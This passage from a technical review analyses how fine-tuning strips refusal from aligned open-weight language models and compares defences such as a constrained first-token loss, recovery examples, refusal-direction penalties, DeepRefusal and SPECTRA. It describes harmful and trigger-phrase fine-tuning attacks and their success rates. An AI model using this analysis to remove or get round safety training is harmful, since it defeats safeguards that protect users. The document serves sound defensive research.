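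An effect of 1 means that copying a single activation transferred the whole difference. The effect grew with depth. Copying the final layer's activation from the original version into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin, and copying the fine-tuned version's activation into the original made the original's margin negative.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change, but this test can't show that by itself. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so replacing the activation there replaces almost everything that determines the next token. The effect would be close to 1 wherever in the network the change had occurred. The effect's growth with depth is more informative, because if fine-tuning had changed only the early layers, copying an activation from the middle of the network should already have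 restored most of the margin. But this comparison still underestimates the early layers' contribution, because the later layers also attend to the request's tokens, and those activations still came from the recipient.

The tests suggest that refusal is outweighed late in the network, but they don't locate the change in one layer. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that late MLP updates supply most of the push towards refusal words. It also fits with the fact that a few safety examples were enough to restore refusal in these models.

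### Flat or sharp curvature

Springer and colleagues' theory requires refusals to depend strongly on a few directions in weight space. They call this sharp curvature and think it is why alignment is fragile. Guo and colleagues, however, report that safety training makes the curvature flatter.

The measure of sharpness for each weight matrix was the largest eigenvalue of its estimated Fisher information. The estimate was the average of ggᵀ over 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, where g is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability with respect to that matrix.

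The two papers agree that sensitivity is concentrated. In Guo and colleagues' baseline model, the top direction accounted for 49% of the total across the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. The papers disagree about how safety training affects the size of the sensitivity. In most layers, the largest eigenvalues were about 100 times smaller in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples than in the baseline. Springer and colleagues measured how steeply the eigenvalues decline in models that were already aligned, so their results don't show whether alignment had made them larger or smaller.

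Much of the flattening may occur because the model has become more confident in refusing. In the two-outcome model, the slope of a refusal's log-probability with respect to the margin is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing, so Guo and colleagues' measure is proportional to (1 − p)². If p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, this falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, a factor of 100, even if the margin depends on the weights exactly as before. Guo and colleagues also took the requests for this measurement from the data they had used for the extra safety training, so the model was probably very confident about them.

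Flat curvature also does not protect a model against harmful training data. SFT on harmful answers lowers the margin by k·p per step, which is close to its maximum when the model almost always refuses and the curvature is close to zero. The curvature rises as the margin shrinks, so a model that looks flat before fine-tuning can look sharp partway through.

After the 25 steps on Alpaca, the largest curvature eigenvalue in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues see this "re-sharpening" as the mechanism behind the loss of refusal. It could equally be a consequence, since refusals had become less probable and less probable text produces larger gradients. But lower confidence alone should have raised the curvature in every layer, and it continued to fall in the middle layers, so something specific to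 the late layers changed. Measurements during the 25 steps could show whether the curvature rises before or after the margin falls.

### Step counts across runs

The table lists the main runs. The step counts for Guo and colleagues and for the harmful run on Gemma are the number of examples divided by the batch size, multiplied by the number of epochs. A dash marks a missing value.

| Model | Training data | Batch size | Steps | Result |
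|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | 100 harmful answers | 64 | 6 | ASR 1.5% → 87.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT (Qi and colleagues) | 100 harmful answers | 64 | about 39 | ASR 1.8% → 81.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Dialogue summaries | 64 | 10 | ASR 1.5% → 22.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Database queries | 64 | 10 | ASR 1.5% → 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Guo and colleagues) | 100 Alpaca examples | 20 | 25 | ASR 6.2% → 75.4% |
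| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | 100 Alpaca examples | 32 | about 16 | ASR 6.2% → 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 32 | about 780 | ASR 6.2% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA (Asif and Amiri) | 10 harmful examples | — | — | ASR — → 69–75% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, LoRA (Du and colleagues) | 16,659 harmless examples | — | — (10 epochs) | ASR 6.1% → 61.2% |
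| 40 LoRA runs (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*) | Harmless | — | 200 | Refusal weaker in 22 runs |
| Five models (*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*) | Harmful | — | — | Probability of a refusal opening 0.52–0.92 → 0.03–0.07 |

The step counts don't reliably rank the models by fragility, partly because the tests differ. Qi and colleagues count only replies with the top harmfulness rating, while Du and colleagues count every reply without a stock refusal phrase and include jailbreak prompts.

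The learning rates also differ. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama, which gives a limit of 0.00012 after six steps. Guo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ when training all the weights, which gives a limit of 0.00125 after 25 steps, about ten times as large.

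Converting step counts in this way is only approximate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) counted the steps a version of Llama-3.1-8B took to relearn knowledge that earlier training had removed. It took about 120 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 33 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 26 at 8 × 10⁻⁶. An eightfold increase in the learning rate reduced the number of steps by a factor of 4.6, not 8. Relearning knowledge also differs from losing refusal, so the factor may not carry over.

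With LoRA, the learning rate applies to the small added matrices, and the model's weights change by their product, so the rate isn't directly comparable to one for training all the weights. Guo and colleagues used a rate four times as high for LoRA, yet after 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% without it. The LoRA run was shorter, at about 16 steps instead of 25, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. With 5,000 examples, LoRA weakened refusal too. It protects much less against harmful data, since Asif and Amiri's ten examples were enough to weaken refusal.

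Model size may also affect how fast refusal disappears. If AdamW moves every weight by the same amount, a model with ten times as many weights moves about 3.2 times as far, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of weights. The larger model might then lose refusal in fewer steps, or its margin might be less sensitive to each weight, which would cancel the effect. Asif and Amiri's results for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were similar at the end of training, but they don't show which model lost refusal sooner. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones are equally fragile.

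## Tests that protect the first tokens or the refusal direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning that erases refusal also changes the predictions for the first output tokens and the refusal direction, but these changes could be side effects. Defences that prevent one of these changes while the rest of the training goes ahead can test whether it causes the loss of refusal. If it does, preventing it should preserve refusal.

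A defence can also preserve refusal by stopping the model from learning anything, whether or not refusal depends on the first tokens or a single direction. A good test therefore checks that the model still learned its new task, and ideally compares the defence with a similar restriction on other tokens or directions.

### A loss that restrains the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues replaced the SFT loss with one that limits how far the model can move from the aligned model at each output position. For token t of a training example, let ρₜ be the fine-tuned model's probability for that token divided by the aligned model's. The loss is

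−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln ρₜ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The constant βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. Its role is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary SFT gradient for that token multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2/(1 + ρₜ^βₜ).

Before training, ρₜ and the weight are both 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary SFT. As the token becomes more likely, the weight falls and the position contributes less to further updates. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, ρₜ is 100, and the weight is 0.77 with β = 0.1, 0.18 with β = 0.5 and 0.0002 with β = 2.

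Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary SFT | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
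| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The models still learned useful tasks under constrained training. Llama scored 50.1 on summaries, compared with 51.7 after ordinary SFT, and 98.5 on database queries, compared with 99.1. The largest gap was in mathematics, where ordinary SFT raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained training raised it to 37.4%. Gemma learned mathematics equally well with either method.

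Qi and colleagues also tried the same β at every position in Llama, which provides the comparison with restrictions placed elsewhere.

| β | ASR after harmful training | Accuracy after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5, then 2 for four tokens, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 37.4% |

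The settings in the second and last rows differ only at the first five positions, yet the ASR is 86.2% in one and 4.6% in the other. This is strong evidence that harmful fine-tuning removes refusal from Llama-2 by changing its predictions for the first few tokens. It is weaker evidence that the constrained model is safe in other respects. Training still pushed the model towards harmful text at later positions, so it could have learned to continue harmful answers even though it rarely starts them.

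The two-outcome model gives an idea of the delay to expect. With the constraint, the refusal margin falls by k·p·w per step instead of k·p. The table shows how many steps it then takes to reach even odds of refusal.

| β at the opening | Steps from 1% answers | Steps from 0.01% answers |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.6/k | 10.2/k |
| 0.1 | 6.3/k | 14/k |
| 0.5 | 13/k | 119/k |
| 2 | about 1,540/k | about 15 million/k |

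Under the constraint, the loss limits the *ratio* by which a probability can grow, so making the aligned model a hundred times less likely to answer can multiply the number of steps by nine or more. Refusing more reliably at the start can therefore add a lot of protection with this loss, though it adds little under ordinary SFT.

With k = 2.24, the value fitted to the unprotected run, a constraint of 0.5 would delay a 50% chance of answering until about step 6 if the chance started at 1%, or step 53 if it started at 0.01%. The actual run with β = 0.5 everywhere had an ASR of only 7.2% after about 39 steps, which fits the lower starting chance better. The comparison is loose because a real refusal depends on several tokens.

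### The first ten steps

The constrained loss offers no protection at the very start of fine-tuning, when every weight is 1, which is a problem if refusal can disappear within six steps. Qi and colleagues therefore used a *warm-up*, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They also tested the warm-up and the constraint separately in Llama-2.

| Training data and loss | ASR without warm-up | ASR with warm-up |
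|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Harmful answers, constrained | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries, ordinary SFT | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Dialogue summaries, constrained | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries, ordinary SFT | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Database queries, constrained | 2.0% | 3.2% |

In fine-tuning on harmful data, the warm-up gives no protection by itself, but it makes the constraint much more effective. On dialogue summaries, the warm-up provides nearly all the protection. On database queries, either one is enough.

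The quadratic and quartic laws for how harmless training damages refusal make the damage depend on training time, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the test on summaries, lowering the learning rate for ten early steps out of more than 600 shortened the training time by only about 1%, but it prevented most of the damage, and the model learned to write summaries just as well. In this model, the damage came from a few large early updates, as Qi and colleagues had suspected, rather than from a slow build-up over the whole run.

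### Recovery examples

Besides constraining the loss during later fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues tried making the alignment itself deeper. They built 256 *recovery examples*, each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to stop partway without learning to write the harmful part. The harmful beginning was empty half of the time and otherwise had a random length of 1 to 100 tokens. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples for ten epochs, together with its own replies to harmless instructions so that it would not change in other ways.

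| Harmful tokens supplied | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose substantially at later positions in harmful answers. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Such training can therefore make alignment deeper with little loss in the quality of the model's replies.

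Deeper alignment protected much less against harmful fine-tuning. After training on the 100 harmful answers, the deeper model had an ASR of 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. With the trigger phrase, the rates were 80.0% and 90.9%. This agrees with the prediction that depth alone should add few steps. But Qi and colleagues report only the final results of these runs, so the deeper model could have lost refusal more slowly or levelled off at a lower ASR.

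The deeper model's ASR was low after training on harmless data, at 2.1% for summaries and 3.8% for database queries. Extra safety training doesn't always preserve refusal. In the runs by Guo and colleagues, models trained on 256 extra safety examples lost more refusal than the standard models.

When fine-tuned on harmful data with the constrained loss, the more deeply aligned model had an ASR of 5.2%, no better than the original model's 4.6%. Constraining the first tokens was evidently enough in this test, whether or not the alignment was deep.

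### A penalty on movement along the refusal direction

Du and colleagues, who had measured how the refusal direction rotates during fine-tuning, tested whether preventing this would preserve refusal. Their method, ProCon, computes the refusal direction r at each layer of the original model and keeps it fixed. For every token of a training reply, it records the component z₀ = r·x of the original activation. During training, it adds a penalty for changes in that component:

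loss = SFT loss + α × Σ |z − z₀|,

where the sum covers all layers and all tokens of the reply. If a token's component was 2 in the original model and is 3.5 in the fine-tuned one, that layer and token add 1.5α to the loss. The activation can move freely in every perpendicular direction.

Du and colleagues tried a weak penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training and a strong one (α of 1 or 2) only in the early epochs. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data, because the refusal direction is defined by the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions, and the data otherwise covered only the harmless ones. The table gives Llama 2's average ASR over the same six tests, most of which are jailbreaks.

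| Method | Harmless data | Same data plus 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 67.1% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 56.0% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 39.8% |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% | 46.4% |
| Safety examples and weak penalty | 17.0% | 21.6% |
| Safety examples and strong early penalty | 12.9% | 15.2% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed between 65% and 67% in all these runs, so the penalty did not work by preventing learning. The strong early penalty did better than the weak one, even though its later epochs had no penalty. As with the warm-up, much of the damage seems to depend on the early part of training. The strong early penalty needs a longer training run, because the model makes little progress on its task during the penalised epochs.

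The penalty has a smaller effect on plain harmful requests than in these averages. After training with harmful examples, the average harmfulness rating on AdvBench was 3.42 with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.72 with the strong early penalty, 1.68 with safety examples alone and 1.58 with both, so most of the reduction came from the safety examples. But on one set of jailbreak prompts, adding the penalty to the safety examples lowered the rating from 3.80 to 1.08.

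Results also varied between models. On harmless data, the weak penalty lowered Qwen2's ASR from 69.1% to 36.3%, but lowered Llama 3's only from 71.3% to 62.7%. With the strong early penalty and safety examples, the rates fell to 17.6% for Qwen2 and 9.2% for Llama 3.

The penalty reduced the rotation of the refusal direction, particularly in the deeper layers, and the combination that reduced it most also preserved refusal best. But safety examples also reduced the rotation, and they teach refusal in other ways too. The runs without safety examples are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that movement along the direction causes part of the loss of refusal.

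### RefusalGuard

Asif and Amiri protected a refusal cone instead of a single direction. Their method, RefusalGuard, keeps the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its activations. If an edit changes the activation h to h + δ, the penalty is

λ × ‖Pδ‖²,

where P projects δ onto the span of the original cone and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An edit perpendicular to the cone costs nothing. Du and colleagues penalise any change in an activation's component along the direction, whichever layer caused it, while this penalty applies only to the edit itself.

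Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples and compared RefusalGuard with LoRA and with two existing methods that protect safety by changing activations. The table shows the range over three benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B ASR | Gemma-2-9B ASR |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69–75% | 68–74% |
| Circuit Breaker | 22–27% | 25–30% |
| RepBend | 11–15% | 13–18% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–3.0% |

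Comparing RefusalGuard with LoRA doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because RefusalGuard also edits activations while LoRA trains added weights. A fairer test is to switch the penalty on and off within RefusalGuard. Asif and Amiri did this for Llama and recorded the ASR at several checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | ASR without penalty | ASR with penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% |
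| 100 | 11% | 8% |
| 200 | 17% | 9% |
| 400 | 23% | 10% |
| 700 | 31% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 12% |

The penalty reduced the rise in ASR from 34 points to 5, so refusal weakened about seven times more slowly. With λ = 0.5, the final ASR was still 7%. The utility score was 0.781 without the penalty, 0.772 with λ = 0.1 and 0.749 with λ = 0.5. Among the experiments on the refusal direction, this is the most direct evidence that protecting the direction slows the loss of refusal.

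Asif and Amiri varied the dimension of the cone, the layer and the strength of the penalty. A further comparison with a random subspace of the same size would show whether the protected directions have to be the refusal directions. A random subspace would probably restrict training very little, because it would cover only a few dimensions out of thousands, but this is a guess.

The low ASR figures also need care because they conflict with the harmfulness ratings. This ASR counts every reply that isn't a refusal, so it should be at least as high as the share of very harmful replies. But for Llama on AdvBench, RefusalGuard gave an ASR of 0.9%, while 21% of the replies received one of the top harmfulness ratings. On another benchmark, the figures were 2% and 33%. Either many replies contained both a refusal and harmful content, or one of the two measures is wrong. By the harmfulness ratings,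 RefusalGuard lowered the share of very harmful replies on AdvBench from 67% to 21%, which is an improvement but far from complete protection.

Utility fell more in the harmful runs than in the test of λ. Llama's math accuracy was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA. When the training data consisted of medical questions, accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two methods, and the ASR was 4–5% with RefusalGuard and 33–38% with LoRA.

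### Refusing without the direction

The penalties of Du and colleagues and of Asif and Amiri keep the refusal direction in place. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead trained models to refuse when the direction is missing. Their method, DeepRefusal, ablates the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training. It selects each layer, and each position within a selected layer, with a probability of 0.5, so it changes about a quarter of all activations. The model still has to refuse, so it must learn to do so using other features. The training data also includes responses that begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens, much like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.

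Xie and colleagues tested these two components separately in Llama-3-8B. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when they ablated the refusal direction and when they supplied a harmful opening.

| Training | ASR with direction ablated | ASR with harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard chat model | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusals | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
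| Refusals with random ablation | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each component protects against one intervention and does almost nothing against the other. Shallow alignment and dependence on a single direction are therefore separate weaknesses, and training can remove either one without the other. This is compatible with the direction setting the first tokens, because a model that no longer needs the direction to open with a refusal is still vulnerable when someone else has already written the opening.

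The choice of direction mattered. When Xie and colleagues ablated a different direction at each layer during training, instead of the direction chosen for its effect on refusal, later ablation still raised the ASR to 77.4%.

In Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal partly moved refusal to another single direction instead of spreading it more widely. After training, ablating the original direction gave an attack success rate of 0%, but ablating a direction recomputed from the trained model gave 36.9%. Training with random ablation also made Llama-3 refuse more harmless test requests (28.5%, compared with 20.0% without it) and lowered its score on a conversation benchmark from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

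Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning from their work. If the effect of harmful fine-tuning spreads from a few examples to other requests because those requests share one direction, a model with several independent routes to refusal might lose it more slowly. But SFT on harmful answers could weaken all the routes at once, just as it can weaken refusal at every output position. Fine-tuning a DeepRefusal model on harmful answers and counting the steps until it stops refusing would test this.

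### Repairing refusal after it is lost

Guo and colleagues found that restoring refusal after fine-tuning takes very little training. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in models that had lost refusal after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. If they used the same settings as for their original safety training (five epochs with a batch size of 20), the repair with ten examples took about five steps. This suggests that fine-tuning had not erased everything the models learned in safety training, because restoring refusal should then have taken about as much training as teaching it the first time.

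The repair restored refusal but not the other abilities the training had damaged. One Llama version had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, and the repair changed its score by only about 2 points. These benchmarks would not show whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests, a risk when the only new examples are refusals.

Guo and colleagues also repaired refusal without any training by making each reply begin with a phrase like "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They argue that the model must still have had its knowledge of safety, because a fixed phrase contains none.

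The argument doesn't rule out erasure, because a refusal opening also made the replies of base models much safer, and they had no safety training to preserve. The difference between the two Llama versions is better evidence. If the effect came only from pretraining, the opening should have helped both about equally, but it helped the one with more safety training much more. Some of what that training taught evidently survived, even if it was only how to finish a refusal.

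### Restoring the direction without retraining

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repaired models by editing their weights directly. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original chat model and changes a weight matrix W in one layer of the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + α × r rᵀ Π W.

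Here Π projects onto the outputs that the matrix produces most strongly on harmful requests. If the matrix originally produced the output h, it now produces

h′ = h + α × (r·Πh) × r.

The edit therefore strengthens the part of the output that already lies along the refusal direction. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 2.5) and Π leaves h unchanged, the component along r is 5. With α = 0.1, the edit adds 0.5 × r and raises the component to 5.5. If the component were 0, the edit would add nothing. It should add little on harmless requests, because the outputs on those requests have less in common with the outputs on harmful ones.

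Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA to five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. It restored refusal most clearly in a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 21% to 0% on plain harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful finance requests. False refusals on 1,000 harmless instructions rose by 1.3 percentage points in that model and by at most 0.3 points in the others.

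The gains were uneven elsewhere. The three Llama-2 models already had an ASR of 0% on plain requests, so they could improve only on jailbreaks and on requests from their own field. In the medical version, the ASR on harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6%. In the finance version, two of the jailbreak tests showed no change. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the strength of the edit and the size of the subspace for each model, so the method is not fully automatic.

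They compared the original model's refusal direction with one recomputed from the fine-tuned medical Llama, using a simpler version of the edit that omits Π. One automated jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time without any edit, 25% with the recomputed direction and 4% with the original one. The fine-tuned model's later layers could evidently still turn the original direction into refusals. A recomputed direction may have rotated without becoming the one that best controls refusal, so rotation may not be a direct measure of lost safety.

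### Erased or overridden

SPECTRA also provides evidence that fine-tuning had not erased refusal, because its edit mostly strengthens an existing signal and could hardly work if that signal were gone. Chhabra and colleagues measured how much the edited layer of the medical Llama contributed along the refusal direction on harmful requests. The contribution was about a quarter smaller than in the original chat model. Almost all of the drop came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to the layer's own weights. This model still refused plain harmful requests, so the measurement shows how refusal weakens but not what remains once a model stops refusing.

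Guo and colleagues' models had stopped refusing most plain requests, but a refusal signal survived in their late layers. This and the quick repair suggest that harmless fine-tuning leaves intact much of what a model needs to refuse, and mostly overrides it by strengthening the tendency to answer.

The case is weaker for harmful fine-tuning. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the late layers no longer predicted refusal words, which looks more like the last step was removed. A stricter test would compare how many examples it takes to restore refusal in the damaged model with how many it takes to teach refusal to the base model under the same settings. If the damaged model needed at least as many, there would be little reason to say that anything had survived.

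If a few training steps can restore refusal, the model has probably stayed close to the boundary between refusing and answering, and a few more steps of the wrong training could make it stop refusing again.

### More data and less cooperative users

Most of these tests used one dataset size and one set of training settings. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of data for LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), two general methods that don't target refusal. ASAM favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The table shows the ASR after training on 100 and on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

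| Starting model | All weights | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 75.4% → 71.2% | 2.4% → 44.8% | 63.3% → 68.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6% → 67.6% | 11.0% → 31.2% | 42.1% → 49.4% |
| Qwen, standard | 63.6% → 57.9% | 4.5% → 9.1% | 32.7% → 60.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra safety examples | 67.5% → 57.6% | 2.5% → 16.7% | 24.5% → 34.2% |

Both methods protected less with more data, although LoRA still helped considerably in Qwen. ASAM, which seeks flat regions during training, is also a test of whether sharp curvature causes the loss of refusal. If it did, ASAM should have protected the models well, but in the standard Llama model it lowered the ASR after 100 examples only from 75.4% to 63.3%. Curvature may contribute, but this result gives little reason to consider it the main cause.

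A defence that holds for 39 steps might fail after 1,000, or at a higher learning rate. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for defended models, therefore tests them under longer and more varied training. The constrained loss slows changes to the first tokens but doesn't prevent them, because the weight wₜ becomes small but never reaches zero. Kazdan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also found that fine-tuning can do harm beyond the first tokens.

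The constrained loss and both penalties on the refusal direction work only if the person running the training uses them. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require them, and Qi and colleagues propose their loss for exactly that setting. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary SFT instead. Recovery examples and DeepRefusal change the model before its release, so their effects remain in the downloaded weights. But Llama-2 with recovery examples reached an ASR of 55.2% after ordinary SFT on 100 harmful answers.
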